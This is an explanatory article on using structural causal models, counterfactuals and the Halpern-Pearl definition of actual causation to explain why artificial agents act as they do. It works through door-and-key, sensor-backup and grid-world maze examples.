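# Structural causal models for explaining agent decisions, and the problem of very complex variables

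## What is a structural causal model, and how does it describe an agent?

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of a system that can be used to calculate what causes what, and what would have happened if something had been different. It consists of variables, an equation for each variable that the model explains, and a probability distribution over outside influences. Researchers in genetics, economics, epidemiology and computer science all helped develop such models. Researchers who study artificial agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions) use these models to give the question "why did the agent do that?" an exact meaning.

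The geneticist Sewall Wright made the first attempt at a structural causal model in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the theory its present form in the mid-1990s. Wright's difficulty, as Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), was that an algebraic equation doesn't show which variable causes which. Suppose the severity y of a symptom depends on the severity x of a disease, so that y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging this gives x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. Wright therefore added arrows pointing from cause to effect. A structural equation is best read as a line of code in which the quantities on the right determine the quantity on the left, and not the reverse.

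Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025), give the definition in its usual four parts:

- a set U of exogenous variables, which the model takes as given from outside;
- a set V of endogenous variables, which the model explains;
- a set F of functions, one for each endogenous variable, giving its value from its direct causes;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

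All the randomness in the model comes from P(U), the probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Once those variables have values, the equations determine all the others, provided that no variable causes itself, even indirectly. Standard models exclude such cycles.

The graph can be drawn directly from the equations. Each endogenous variable becomes a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the first variable appears in the second one's equation. If two equations share an outside influence, or their outside influences are correlated, a dashed two-headed arrow joins the two nodes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, the graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out an influence, while drawing one only allows for an influence of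 whatever strength.

### A door, a key and a reward

Take an agent that crosses a room towards a door. If its route passes a key, it picks the key up. The door opens for an agent with the key, and it also opens if somebody left it unlocked. Behind the door there may or may not be a reward. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the equations are:

- Key = Passes
- Door = 1 if Key = 1 or Unlocked = 1, otherwise 0
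- Reward = Door × Stocked

Key, Door and Reward are endogenous. The other three variables are set outside the model, independently of each other: the route passes the key with probability 0.5, the door is unlocked with probability 0.2, and the room behind it holds a reward with probability 0.5. The graph is Key → Door → Reward. It has no arrow from Key to Reward, which represents the assumption that the key affects the reward only through the door.

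Three yes-or-no influences give eight possible episodes, few enough to list in a table. The last column gives the reward the agent would get if something kept it from having the key.

| Passes | Unlocked | Stocked | Probability | Key | Door | Reward | Reward if Key were 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
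| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**Observing.** Someone finds the door open and wonders whether the agent has the key. The door is open in six of the eight rows, which have a total probability of 0.60. The agent has the key in four of those six, which have a total probability of 0.50. The probability that the agent has the key, given that the door is open, is therefore 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. This is ordinary conditional probability and needs no causal model.

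**Intervening.** Now an experimenter props the door open. In the model, she replaces the equation for Door with Door = 1 and leaves the other equations alone, an operation written do(Door = 1). The probability that the agent has the key is 0.50, the same as without the intervention, because propping the door open doesn't affect whether the agent has the key. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrow into Door but keeps the arrow out of it, so it can affect only variables downstream of Door. If she instead takes the key away, written do(Key = 0), the agent gets the reward with probability 0.10, compared with 0.30 without any intervention.

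In one episode, the agent had the key, the door opened and the agent got the reward. Whether it would have got the reward without the key is a counterfactual question. In *The Mathematics of Causal Inference* (2013), Pearl calculates the answer to such questions in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the outside influences from what happened. Only the sixth and eighth rows fit the episode, so the room certainly held a reward. Their probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, so the chance that the door was unlocked is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.
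2. Change the variable, by replacing the equation for Key with Key = 0.
3. Recompute. Without the key the door opens only if it was unlocked, and the reward is there. The answer is 0.2.

That is twice the 0.10 that the intervention gave, because the intervention averages over all episodes, including those with an empty room, while the counterfactual uses what this episode revealed. An episode does not always reveal something useful, though. If the agent had no key and the door stayed shut, nobody learned what was behind the door, so the probability that the key would have brought a reward is 0.5, the same as do(Key = 1) gives for episodes in general.

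Counterfactuals require more knowledge than interventions do, which matters a good deal when explaining a single action. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) repeats an example that shows this, adapted here to a button and a door. The door opens in one third of episodes when the agent presses the button, and in two thirds when it does not. An outside influence takes the value 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance. In one model, a press opens the door if the value is 0, and without a press the door opens if the value is 1 or 2. In the other, a press also opens the door if the value is 0, but without a press the door opens if the value is 0 or 1. Every possible experiment gives the same frequencies in both models, so randomised testing cannot show which is right. Suppose the agent pressed the button and the door opened, which means the value was 0. In the first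 model the door would have stayed shut without the press, but in the second it would have opened anyway.

### The agent and its world as four equations

An agent and its surroundings form a loop: the world affects what the agent observes, the observation changes its memory, the memory leads to an action and the action changes the world. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, write this as four equations, one for each part of the loop at time step t:

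- world state: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- memory: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
- action: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

The only outside influence is ω, the random seed, a number from which the computer generates all its apparent chance events. W contains the rules of the environment, such as doors needing keys. O determines how much of the world the agent observes. M updates the memory with each new observation, and A selects the action. Together, M and A make up the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed.

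Standard structural causal models exclude cycles, but they can represent the loop between an agent and its world by indexing each variable by time. The action at step 5 affects the world at step 6 and never the world at step 5, so the arrows in the graph unrolled over time all point forward and don't form a cycle.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually describes the world with probabilities instead of equations. For example, a door might open with probability 0.6 after a given action in a given state. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) showed that any partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a world whose state the agent sees only in part, can be rewritten as equations. The conversion moves the chance out of the rule and into a separate noise variable. In the door example,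 a number u is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the door opens whenever u is below 0.6. The door still opens with probability 0.6, but the rule is now deterministic.

In the same framework, changing an agent's policy is an intervention. It replaces the whole function that produces actions, which is a broader change than holding one variable at one value. Buesing and colleagues tried this on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent pushes three boxes onto targets in a ten-by-ten grid, and each tile looks empty nine times out of ten, whatever is on it. The layout of the level is the outside influence. They inferred the layout from a recorded game, then estimated how a different policy would have done on that same level. They found that this gave better estimates of how well a policy performs than inventing new levels from an imperfect model.

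Recent papers keep the same form of model but treat chance differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses separate noise variables for the world, the observation and the action. An analyst can then hold the world's noise fixed while resampling the agent's, which is awkward when a single random seed controls everything. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) infers the noise at each time step from the observed transition, then combines the results into a counterfactual version of the whole episode.

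For most systems, a structural causal model is a guess about how nature works, but for a computer program, the model can be taken from the program itself. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), observes that a program with random choices becomes deterministic once the sequence of random bits it reads is fixed. The random bits correspond to U, and the instructions correspond to F. His example is a simulated race in which a tortoise advances one step at a time and a hare mostly sits still but occasionally leaps. In one run, the hare leaps one place at time 1 and three places at time 3, which brings it level with the tortoise. To find out what would have happened without the first leap, one can replay the program with the same random bits and that leap suppressed. The hare is then one place short at time 3. Ibeling and Icard later proved that for every computable structural causal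 model there is a program with the same probabilities under every computable intervention, and vice versa.

The reverse direction covers a restricted class of programs, and Icard gives an example of what can go wrong outside it. Two neighbours, Bea and Cam, each go to help Alf when he is in trouble, unless they see the other already helping. If Alf is in trouble, both see nobody helping, so both go. But if Alf is in trouble and the program is forced to have Bea helping from the start, Cam stays at home. No set of structural equations over "Alf in trouble", "Bea helps" and "Cam helps" can produce both results, because in such equations, holding a variable at the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing. Giving each variable a time index, as the agent loop already does, solves the problem by making "Bea helps at the start" and "Bea helps at the end" separate variables.

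So the four equations fit a simulated agent in a simulated world exactly, as long as ω includes every source of randomness that the programs use. This also largely solves the problem of the button and the door. Déletang and colleagues can rewind a simulation to step 2, alter the state and run it forward again with the same seed. They can therefore observe the counterfactual, whereas a doctor cannot go back and treat the same patient differently. The result still depends on how the program was written, including how it uses its random numbers. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes this point for worlds with several agents, where different equations can reproduce a decision process perfectly and still give different answers about what would have happened. Two programmers could write simulators with identical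 probabilities and get different counterfactuals for the same episode. For an agent in the physical world, the equations M and A are still in the code, but W and O are assumptions again.

### Three things to model

"Why did the agent pick up the key?" is at least three questions, and they call for models of different things.

One can model the world the agent acts in. The relevant equations are W and O, and the model treats the agent's action as an input to the world. Such a model can show what the action caused. For example, the key opened the door, and without it the agent would probably not have got the reward. Many everyday explanations cite a consequence in this way ("it took the key to get through the door"). However, they assume that the agent acted because of that consequence, which a model of the world alone cannot confirm.

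One can also model the agent's behaviour from outside, using variables for features of the situation and the response, such as the colour of the key, its distance, and whether the agent picks it up. The model leaves out the agent's memory and uses a single equation to relate the situation to the response. This kind of model can show which features made a difference. For example, the agent might take anything yellow, and would have walked past a grey key that opened the same door. It would then be wrong to say that the agent took the key because it opens the door, even though the key does open it. Déletang and colleagues work at this level, with variables like "agent takes left path", and analysts can test such models by altering the environment, without examining the agent's internals.

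The third target is the computation inside the agent, the functions M and A. Explaining it means describing the steps that led from the observation to the action. Two agents might both take yellow keys and leave grey ones, one because it stores the colour and consults it later, the other because yellow pixels directly trigger a grasping movement. They may behave differently in a new situation even if they behave alike in every situation the analyst has tried. Someone who wants to predict or repair that difference needs to know how each agent computes its action.

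Each model can be correct at its own level, and a fair amount of confusion comes from treating an answer at one level as an answer at another. None of them identifies the cause of a particular action without a further definition of what counts as the cause. In the eighth row of the table, for instance, the agent had the key and the door was also unlocked, so the simple test of removing the key makes no difference.

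### The problem of complex variables

The variable Key has two values. The memory m in the agent loop is also written as one variable, but in a real agent it is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Even a memory with a thousand entries, each either on or off, would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with 302 digits. The function A, written above in one short line, is an entire learned network whose internal settings come from training rather than from a programmer's choices.

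A node like m is a complex variable, which means its value is itself a large structure. (The name has nothing to do with complex numbers.) Agents contain many possible examples, such as a belief about where the key is, a page of reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, or the whole policy, which Buesing and colleagues already treat as replaceable.

A variable in a structural causal model may range over any set of values, however large, and a computer can still carry out the three-step calculation. But the resulting explanations are uninformative when the variable is very complex. For example, the explanation for why the agent turned left at step 40 is that its memory, m₄₀, had a certain value, which A turns into "left". The same kind of explanation fits every action the agent will ever take, because an arrow from memory to action is compatible with almost any behavior.

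Interventions on the memory are also hard to interpret. Setting Key to 0 can only mean one thing, but do(m₄₀ = m′) requires an analyst to choose m′ from that enormous range. Most values in that range would never occur in any episode, and the network's response to one of them may have little to do with how it behaves in use. The analyst could instead copy a memory from another episode, but that memory will differ from the original in many respects at once. If the agent now turns right, it is unclear which difference was responsible.

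The obvious remedy is to use different variables. Making each number in the memory its own node keeps the model exact, but the graph then has thousands of nodes per time step, arrows nearly everywhere, and no node that means anything to a reader. Alternatively, one could replace the whole list with a single yes-or-no variable, "remembers having the key", which would give the explanation most people want. But a variable in a causal model needs a definite way to read its value and a definite way to set it, and the network provides neither for this one. Some pattern in the numbers might represent this memory, but it might be spread across the entire list, or be so mixed up with the agent's record of where the door is that nobody can change one without changing the other. Or there may be no such pattern, and the agent turns left for reasons that have no short description.

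## How is the cause of one particular action traced through the graph?

Even when every variable is as simple as Key, a structural causal model does not by itself identify the cause of one event. Under the obvious test, which lawyers call the but-for test, the key caused the reward if there would have been no reward without it. The test fails when something else would have produced the same result. In the last row of the table of episodes, the key and the unlocked door were each enough to produce the reward, so neither passes the test.

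Engineers build such situations on purpose. Consider a vehicle that has a radar and, as a backup, a camera that signals only if the radar misses an obstacle:

- Radar = Obstacle
- Camera = 1 if Obstacle = 1, CameraOn = 1 and Radar = 0, otherwise 0
- Brake = 1 if Radar = 1 or Camera = 1, otherwise 0

CameraOn is 1 when the camera has power, as it does here. An obstacle appears, the radar signals, the camera does not, and the vehicle brakes. Anyone looking at the log would say that the radar triggered the brake, but if the radar had not signalled, the camera would have, and the vehicle would still have braked.

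### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it. In this version, X = x is an actual cause of an event E, in a given model with given outside influences, if it meets three conditions. X can be one variable or several.

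- AC1: X = x and E both happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other endogenous variables, possibly empty, and an alternative value x′, such that E would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept the value it actually had.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC2 by itself.

AC3 keeps unnecessary events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the main condition, and when W is empty, it is the but-for test. Otherwise, it is the but-for test with the variables in W held at their actual values. The table shows what happens to the vehicle.

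| What the analyst does | Radar | Camera | Brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sets Radar to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets Radar to 0 and holds Camera at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets CameraOn to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row holds fixed the fact that the camera didn't signal. The vehicle doesn't brake in that row, so the radar's signal is a cause. The camera's having power doesn't qualify as a cause in the same way, because the analyst would have to hold Radar at 0, and its actual value was 1.

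If the vehicle is rewired so that the camera signals whenever it detects an obstacle, regardless of the radar, both sensors signal. Setting Radar to 0 leaves Camera at 1, even without freezing it, so the vehicle still brakes. The radar's signal is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is the camera's. Setting both to 0 prevents the braking, so the two signals together are the cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. If the brake needed both signals, each would be a but-for cause, so the definition distinguishes the two designs.

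The older versions count each signal as a cause in either design, because they let the analyst set other variables to values that never occurred, such as a silent camera. This can make the 2001 version give the wrong answer. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision added a condition that rules this out. Halpern's 2015 version doesn't need that condition, because it only lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values.

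Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that freezing facts can look like a trick for getting the right answer, but defend it because it has other uses, such as isolating the influence that one variable has on another along a chosen route (a path-specific effect). They also give a version without structural equations, in which A caused B if, for some true fact C, B would have been false had A been false and C still true. This version works with any theory of counterfactuals, so it covers candidate causes that the original can't express, including beliefs and either-or statements.

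A more serious worry is that the answer depends on which variables the analyst includes. In the door model, Unlocked is an outside influence, and only endogenous variables can be causes or be changed, so in the last row of that table the key is not even part of a cause of the reward. If the analyst gives Unlocked its own equation, the key and the unlocked door together become a cause. The answer also changes for the rewired vehicle if the controller first records whether the radar alone, the camera alone or both have signalled, and brakes on the basis of that record. If the analyst holds "radar alone" and "camera alone" at 0 and silences either sensor, "both" becomes 0 and the vehicle does not brake, so each signal is now a cause by itself.

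Halpern, who gives the forest-fire version of this example, considers this a feature, because someone who puts the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it. That seems reasonable, but it means two analysts can agree about how the vehicle responds to every combination of signals and still disagree about why it braked. Halpern also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

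### The cost of finding causes

A computer can quickly check a proposed set W and alternative value by solving the equations once. Finding W is harder because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional variable. With 20 other variables, there are about a million sets to try.

Halpern proved that deciding whether one variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. His proof turns a logical formula into a causal model in which each letter of the formula is a variable that copies a switch. The switch and all the letters start at 0, and the outcome is 1 only if the switch is on and the formula is true. Turning the switch on changes every letter to 1, except those that the analyst freezes at 0. Choosing W, the set of variables to freeze, is therefore the same task as choosing which letters to make false so that the formula is true.

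If a cause is made up of several variables, the analyst must also check that no smaller set of them would suffice, which raises the computational complexity somewhat, to the class D₁ᴾ. Checking causes under the older definitions is harder still. These are worst-case results, and small graphs are easy to check. But an analyst who splits an agent's memory into a thousand nodes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets to freeze.

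### What counts as an explanation depends on the listener

Suppose someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If she already knows that he spent years making asbestos products, mentioning his job explains nothing, though telling her that asbestos fibres cause cancer might. If she knows about asbestos but not about his job, she needs to hear about the job. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, borrow this example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and build a definition around it. They represent what the listener knows as the set of situations she considers possible. A fact then explains an event for her if:

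- the event happened in every situation she considers possible;
- in each of those situations where the fact is true, it is enough to cause the event;
- no smaller part of the fact would do;
- she considers it possible that the fact is true, and also possible that it is false.

In the rewired vehicle, either signal is enough to make the car brake. Suppose a passenger feels it brake but doesn't know whether the radar signalled, the camera did, or both. "The radar signalled" is an explanation for her. (This definition of explanation relies on the older notion of cause, under which each signal counts individually.) The same sentence explains nothing to a passenger who has seen the radar's warning light, because he already knows the radar signalled and is unsure only whether the camera did too.

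*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) covers listeners who are unsure about the equations as well as the facts. In its forest-fire example, lightning and a dropped match are each an explanation if either alone could start the fire. If the fire needs both, only the two together are an explanation.

Most everyday explanations fall short of the full definition, and Halpern and Pearl grade them. For example, Victoria is tanned and has been to the Canary Islands. She may also have been to a tanning salon, and it may have been cloudy on the islands, in which case the holiday didn't cause the tan. If the listener thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it was sunny, the holiday is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. The presence of oxygen can be a very good partial explanation of a fire but have almost no explanatory power, since it hardly raises the chance of a fire.

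Halpern and Pearl discuss a broken television that has sound but no picture, sometimes because of a faulty tube and sometimes for unknown reasons. If the analyst treats the unknown reasons as an outside influence, the blank screen may have no explanation. If the analyst instead makes them a named endogenous variable, that variable becomes an explanation, although nobody has learned anything. Halpern and Pearl compare this to inventing gods to account for strange events, or naming a cluster of symptoms so that the name can serve as a diagnosis. Complex variables may raise the same problem, as when someone draws a node called "memory" and cites its value as the reason for an action.

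### Tracing a planner's action through its own calculation

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, apply the 2005 definition to agents that plan. Their agent faces a Markov decision process, a world whose state it can see in full and where actions have uncertain results. It plans by calculating the value of each state s, meaning the total reward it can expect from there onwards:

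V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, R is the reward for doing so, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action that gives the maximum. Since these equations produce the agent's policy, Nashed and colleagues use them as the structural equations of a causal model. The method has four steps.

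1. **Build the graph.** The rewards, the transition probabilities, the values and the chosen action become nodes, with arrows following the equations. A separate, smaller graph deals with features of the current state, such as the agent's position. It holds the policy fixed and runs from the features to the state to the action.
2. **Arrange it in layers.** The candidate causes go in the top layer, the action goes in the bottom one, and every arrow must run from one layer to the next. The value equations often prevent this, because if an agent can walk back and forth between two states, the value of each depends on the other. When the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, making a separate copy of each state for each step solves the problem exactly. In other cases the method removes arrows so that influence flows only from distant states to nearer ones, which makes the model an approximation.
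3. **Prune it.** Variables that lie on no route from the candidates to the action can go.
4. **Search it backwards.** The algorithm finds sets of variables in the layer next to the action that cause the action, then looks in the next layer for causes of those, and continues until it reaches the candidates.

The full search is slow, and the published examples come from a simpler procedure called MeanRESP. It changes a candidate set of variables in every possible way and counts how often the action changes. If the action never changes, MeanRESP also changes one other variable, then two, and so on. The result is a responsibility score, which is lower when MeanRESP has to change more of these other variables.

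The test world is a grid with four goals, some hazardous squares and some repair squares, and the robot breaks down if it goes too long without repair. In one scenario the robot turns left, mainly because it is two steps from breaking down (score 0.85). Its position (0.68) and being on an ordinary square (0.60) have lower scores. The robot would have broken down if it had gone straight to the nearest goal.

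Two scenarios with different repair rewards are more revealing. When a repair costs the robot 1 point, the causes of turning left are the rewards at goal 1 (0.30) and goal 3 (0.55). When a repair earns 2 points, the robot plans to stay on a repair square and collect points forever, so the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause. A designer who expected to see goal 1 among the causes would learn that the reward was badly specified. Nashed and colleagues checked the causes in these scenarios by reasoning about the map, which is feasible in a world this small but would not be in a large one.

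In a user study, 189 people from the United States and Canada watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each manoeuvre, they ranked seven explanations, four from the causal method and three from earlier methods that rely on rules of thumb. When a causal and an older explanation cited the same kind of information (features of the state, rewards or transition probabilities), people preferred the causal one. But they preferred an older explanation that cited features of the state to causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities.

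One older explanation was that the car moved to the right lane because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that a collision in the left lane was about 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. This is clearly better, but it is also longer and more specific, so people may have preferred it as much for its completeness as for its causal reasoning. The study measured what people liked but did not test whether the explanations helped them predict the car's behavior.

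The worst-case running time of MeanRESP grows with 2²ⁿ for n features. This factor is 256 for the robot's four features and about a trillion for 20, although Nashed and colleagues point out that the procedure usually stops early. They suggest sampling the alterations for larger problems. The method also needs the planning equations, and a neural network that maps observations directly to actions may contain nothing that corresponds to V(s).

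### When several agents act

Another difficulty arises when one agent's action depends on another's. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic) gives an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of the death, because if we hold fixed that the poison went into the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

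Forbidding the freezing of any variable that depends on the suspected cause would also rule out freezing the silent camera in the backup vehicle, which depends on the radar in the same way. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead start from a smallest set of actions that, if changed together, would have changed the outcome. They count an action in that set as part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the altered run, and otherwise as a background condition.

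In the poisoning example, changing the assassin's action is enough by itself, so the smallest set excludes the bodyguard. In the backup vehicle example, preventing the braking requires that neither the radar nor the camera send a signal. The camera would have been responding to different information, so it is a background condition, and the radar's signal remains the cause. Both answers seem right.

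A standard way to measure an agent's degree of responsibility, due to Hana Chockler and Halpern, is to divide the number of its actions in a cause by the number of all actions in the cause and its background conditions. If an agent appears in several causes, the largest fraction counts. When two sensors are each enough to produce the outcome, each gets 1/2.

Oddly, this rule assigns a responsibility of 1/2 to an assassin who poisons the water but would otherwise have tried later, and 1 to an assassin who would have tried only once. The first gets less because his second opportunity counts as a background condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count an agent's own background conditions, so both assassins get 1. They also take a weighted average over all the causes instead of using only the largest fraction. The analyst chooses the weights, and different choices can shift most of the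 responsibility from one agent to another.

They tested the definitions on Goofspiel, a card game, adapted for two teams of two, using games that the agents' team failed to win. In half of the six-card games, Halpern's definition included at least 2 of the agents' 12 actions in a cause even though the player's information would have changed. Correcting such errors changed the agents' responsibility by 50 to 112% in total, depending on the method, in the games where the change was largest. One five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 different combinations of cause and background conditions, far too many for an explanation of five rounds of cards.

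Responsibility can also mean that somebody could have prevented the outcome. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects that idea to causes. Its example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that brakes if the detector signals. There is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, but the assistant brakes and the car avoids a collision. The detector's signal and the assistant's braking are both but-for causes of the safe outcome.

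They compare causes with abilities by turning the causal model into a game tree. Each agent moves when its variable comes up in the causal order, and its moves are the variable's possible values. Their result is that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy that leads to the opposite outcome while everyone else follows the equations. In the example, the detector can bring about a collision by staying silent.

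One direction of this result needs a correction, because a group that has a strategy leading to the outcome is a cause only if no smaller group within it has one. Kerkhove and colleagues don't check this minimality condition in that part of their proof. For example, the detector and the driver together have a strategy that leads to a collision, but they are not jointly a cause, because the detector has such a strategy on its own. The analyst must know which facts to freeze before using the game tree, so she can't use the tree to find actual causes that depend on frozen facts.

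### Experiments do not settle what this agent would have done

All of these methods need the equations as well as the probabilities. As in the button and door example, two models of the world can match in every experiment and still differ about a single episode. Two models of the agent's internals can differ in the same way, and then they imply different causes for its action.

Let D be 1 if a door is open, let A be 1 if the agent turns right, and let U be a fair coin toss inside the agent. One agent follows the rule A = U and ignores the door. Another follows A = D xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of D and U is 1.

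| Coin U | Door D | A = U | A = D xor U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both agents turn right half the time, whether the door is open or shut, so an experimenter who can't see the coin can't tell them apart by opening and shutting the door. Suppose that in one episode the door was open and the agent turned right. If the agent ignores the door, the coin must have been 1, and the agent would have turned right with the door shut too, so the open door had no effect on its turn. If it is the xor agent, the coin must have been 0, and the agent would have turned left with the door shut, so the open door is a but-for cause of its right turn.

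The simplest remedy is to rerun the program with the same random seed, as in the simulations of Déletang and colleagues, but with a different door. This gives the true answer for that program if each random number still goes to the same decision. If shutting the door makes the program draw one more random number early on, every later decision gets a different number, and the two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the door. Giving each decision its own stream of random numbers avoids this. The remedy also assumes that the analyst wants to explain the way the program happens to use its random numbers as part of its behavior.

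An analyst who has only the probabilities must choose a form for the noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model from Oberst and Sontag. For each possible action, the model draws a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of that action's probability. It then selects the action with the largest total. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the analyst infers which random numbers fit the observed action, keeps them, and substitutes the probabilities that would have applied in the altered situation.

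This model is attractive because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If an agent turned left when the probabilities were 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and the change would have made them 0.8 and 0.2, then the agent would still have turned left. It would be strange if making an action more likely had stopped the agent from taking it. But stability is an assumption about the agent that data on frequencies can't confirm. The responsibility scores from the card game also depend on this assumption, because the opponents in that game played at random.

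In the coin-and-door example, the agent turns each way with probability one half whether the door is open or shut, so the Gumbel-max model always implies that it would have turned the same way if the door had been in the other state. This is correct for the agent that ignores the door but wrong in every episode for the xor agent. Discovering the error would require reading the xor agent's code or rerunning it with the same coin flip.

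## What can experiments on an agent from outside show about its causes?

An analyst often can't read an agent's code, or learns little from it because most of it is a trained network. She can still change the agent's surroundings and watch what it does. Déletang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in six experiments on small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to collect rewards in grid worlds. The analyst in these experiments doesn't know how the agent was trained.

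Each time the experimenter rewinds the simulation and changes something, she starts a new branch with the same past. Some branches begin with an event the system would never produce by itself, such as a lava tile appearing next to the agent. Ordinary runs don't show what follows such an event, so she has to simulate those branches separately.

The analyst builds the causal model herself. After some informal probing, she picks a few variables, such as "the agent ends up on the left", and draws the arrows she wants to test. A program then estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes, usually over 1,000 runs, and adding one to the count for each possible outcome. With two possible outcomes, an agent that chose correctly in all of 250 runs would therefore score 251/252, or 0.996. This figure recurs throughout the results and probably indicates a perfect record.

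### A maze where the floor gives the answer away

The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The floor is either grass or sand, and in ordinary runs each floor type always appears with the pill on the same side. The floor and the pill's position are confounded, meaning that they share a common cause, which here is the program that lays out the maze. An agent that always finds the pill could therefore be following either one. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only on mazes with this match, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. The analyst then moved the pill or changed the floor at random.

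| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst lays the floor that goes with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the analyst lays the floor that goes with right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

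The second row comes from a standard formula that averages over the two floors:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

One of the two terms describes a maze that never occurs naturally, so no amount of watching could have supplied it.

The table also shows how large each effect is. Moving the pill from right to left raises agent A's chance of going left from 0.527 (1 − 0.473) to 0.536, so the pill makes almost no difference. Changing the floor raises the same chance from 0.013 to 0.996. Agent B responds strongly to the pill and barely to the floor. However, moving the pill shows only that agent A doesn't follow the pill, and the analyst had to think of changing the floor to learn what it does follow.

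### Memory, new places, single episodes and imitation

In the second experiment, a floor tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so it can no longer see this cue when it has to turn. Agent a has a memory layer. Agent b has none, but it can walk along the left or right wall and later turn towards whichever wall it is next to, in effect storing the cue in its position. Both turn the correct way at least 97% of the time.

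The analyst pushes each agent to the opposite wall partway along. Agent a still reaches the correct end with probability 0.996. Agent b does so with probability 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other. Agent b is following the wrong wall after the push, since choosing at random would give about 0.5. In the causal model, the only path from the cue to agent b's final turn goes through its position.

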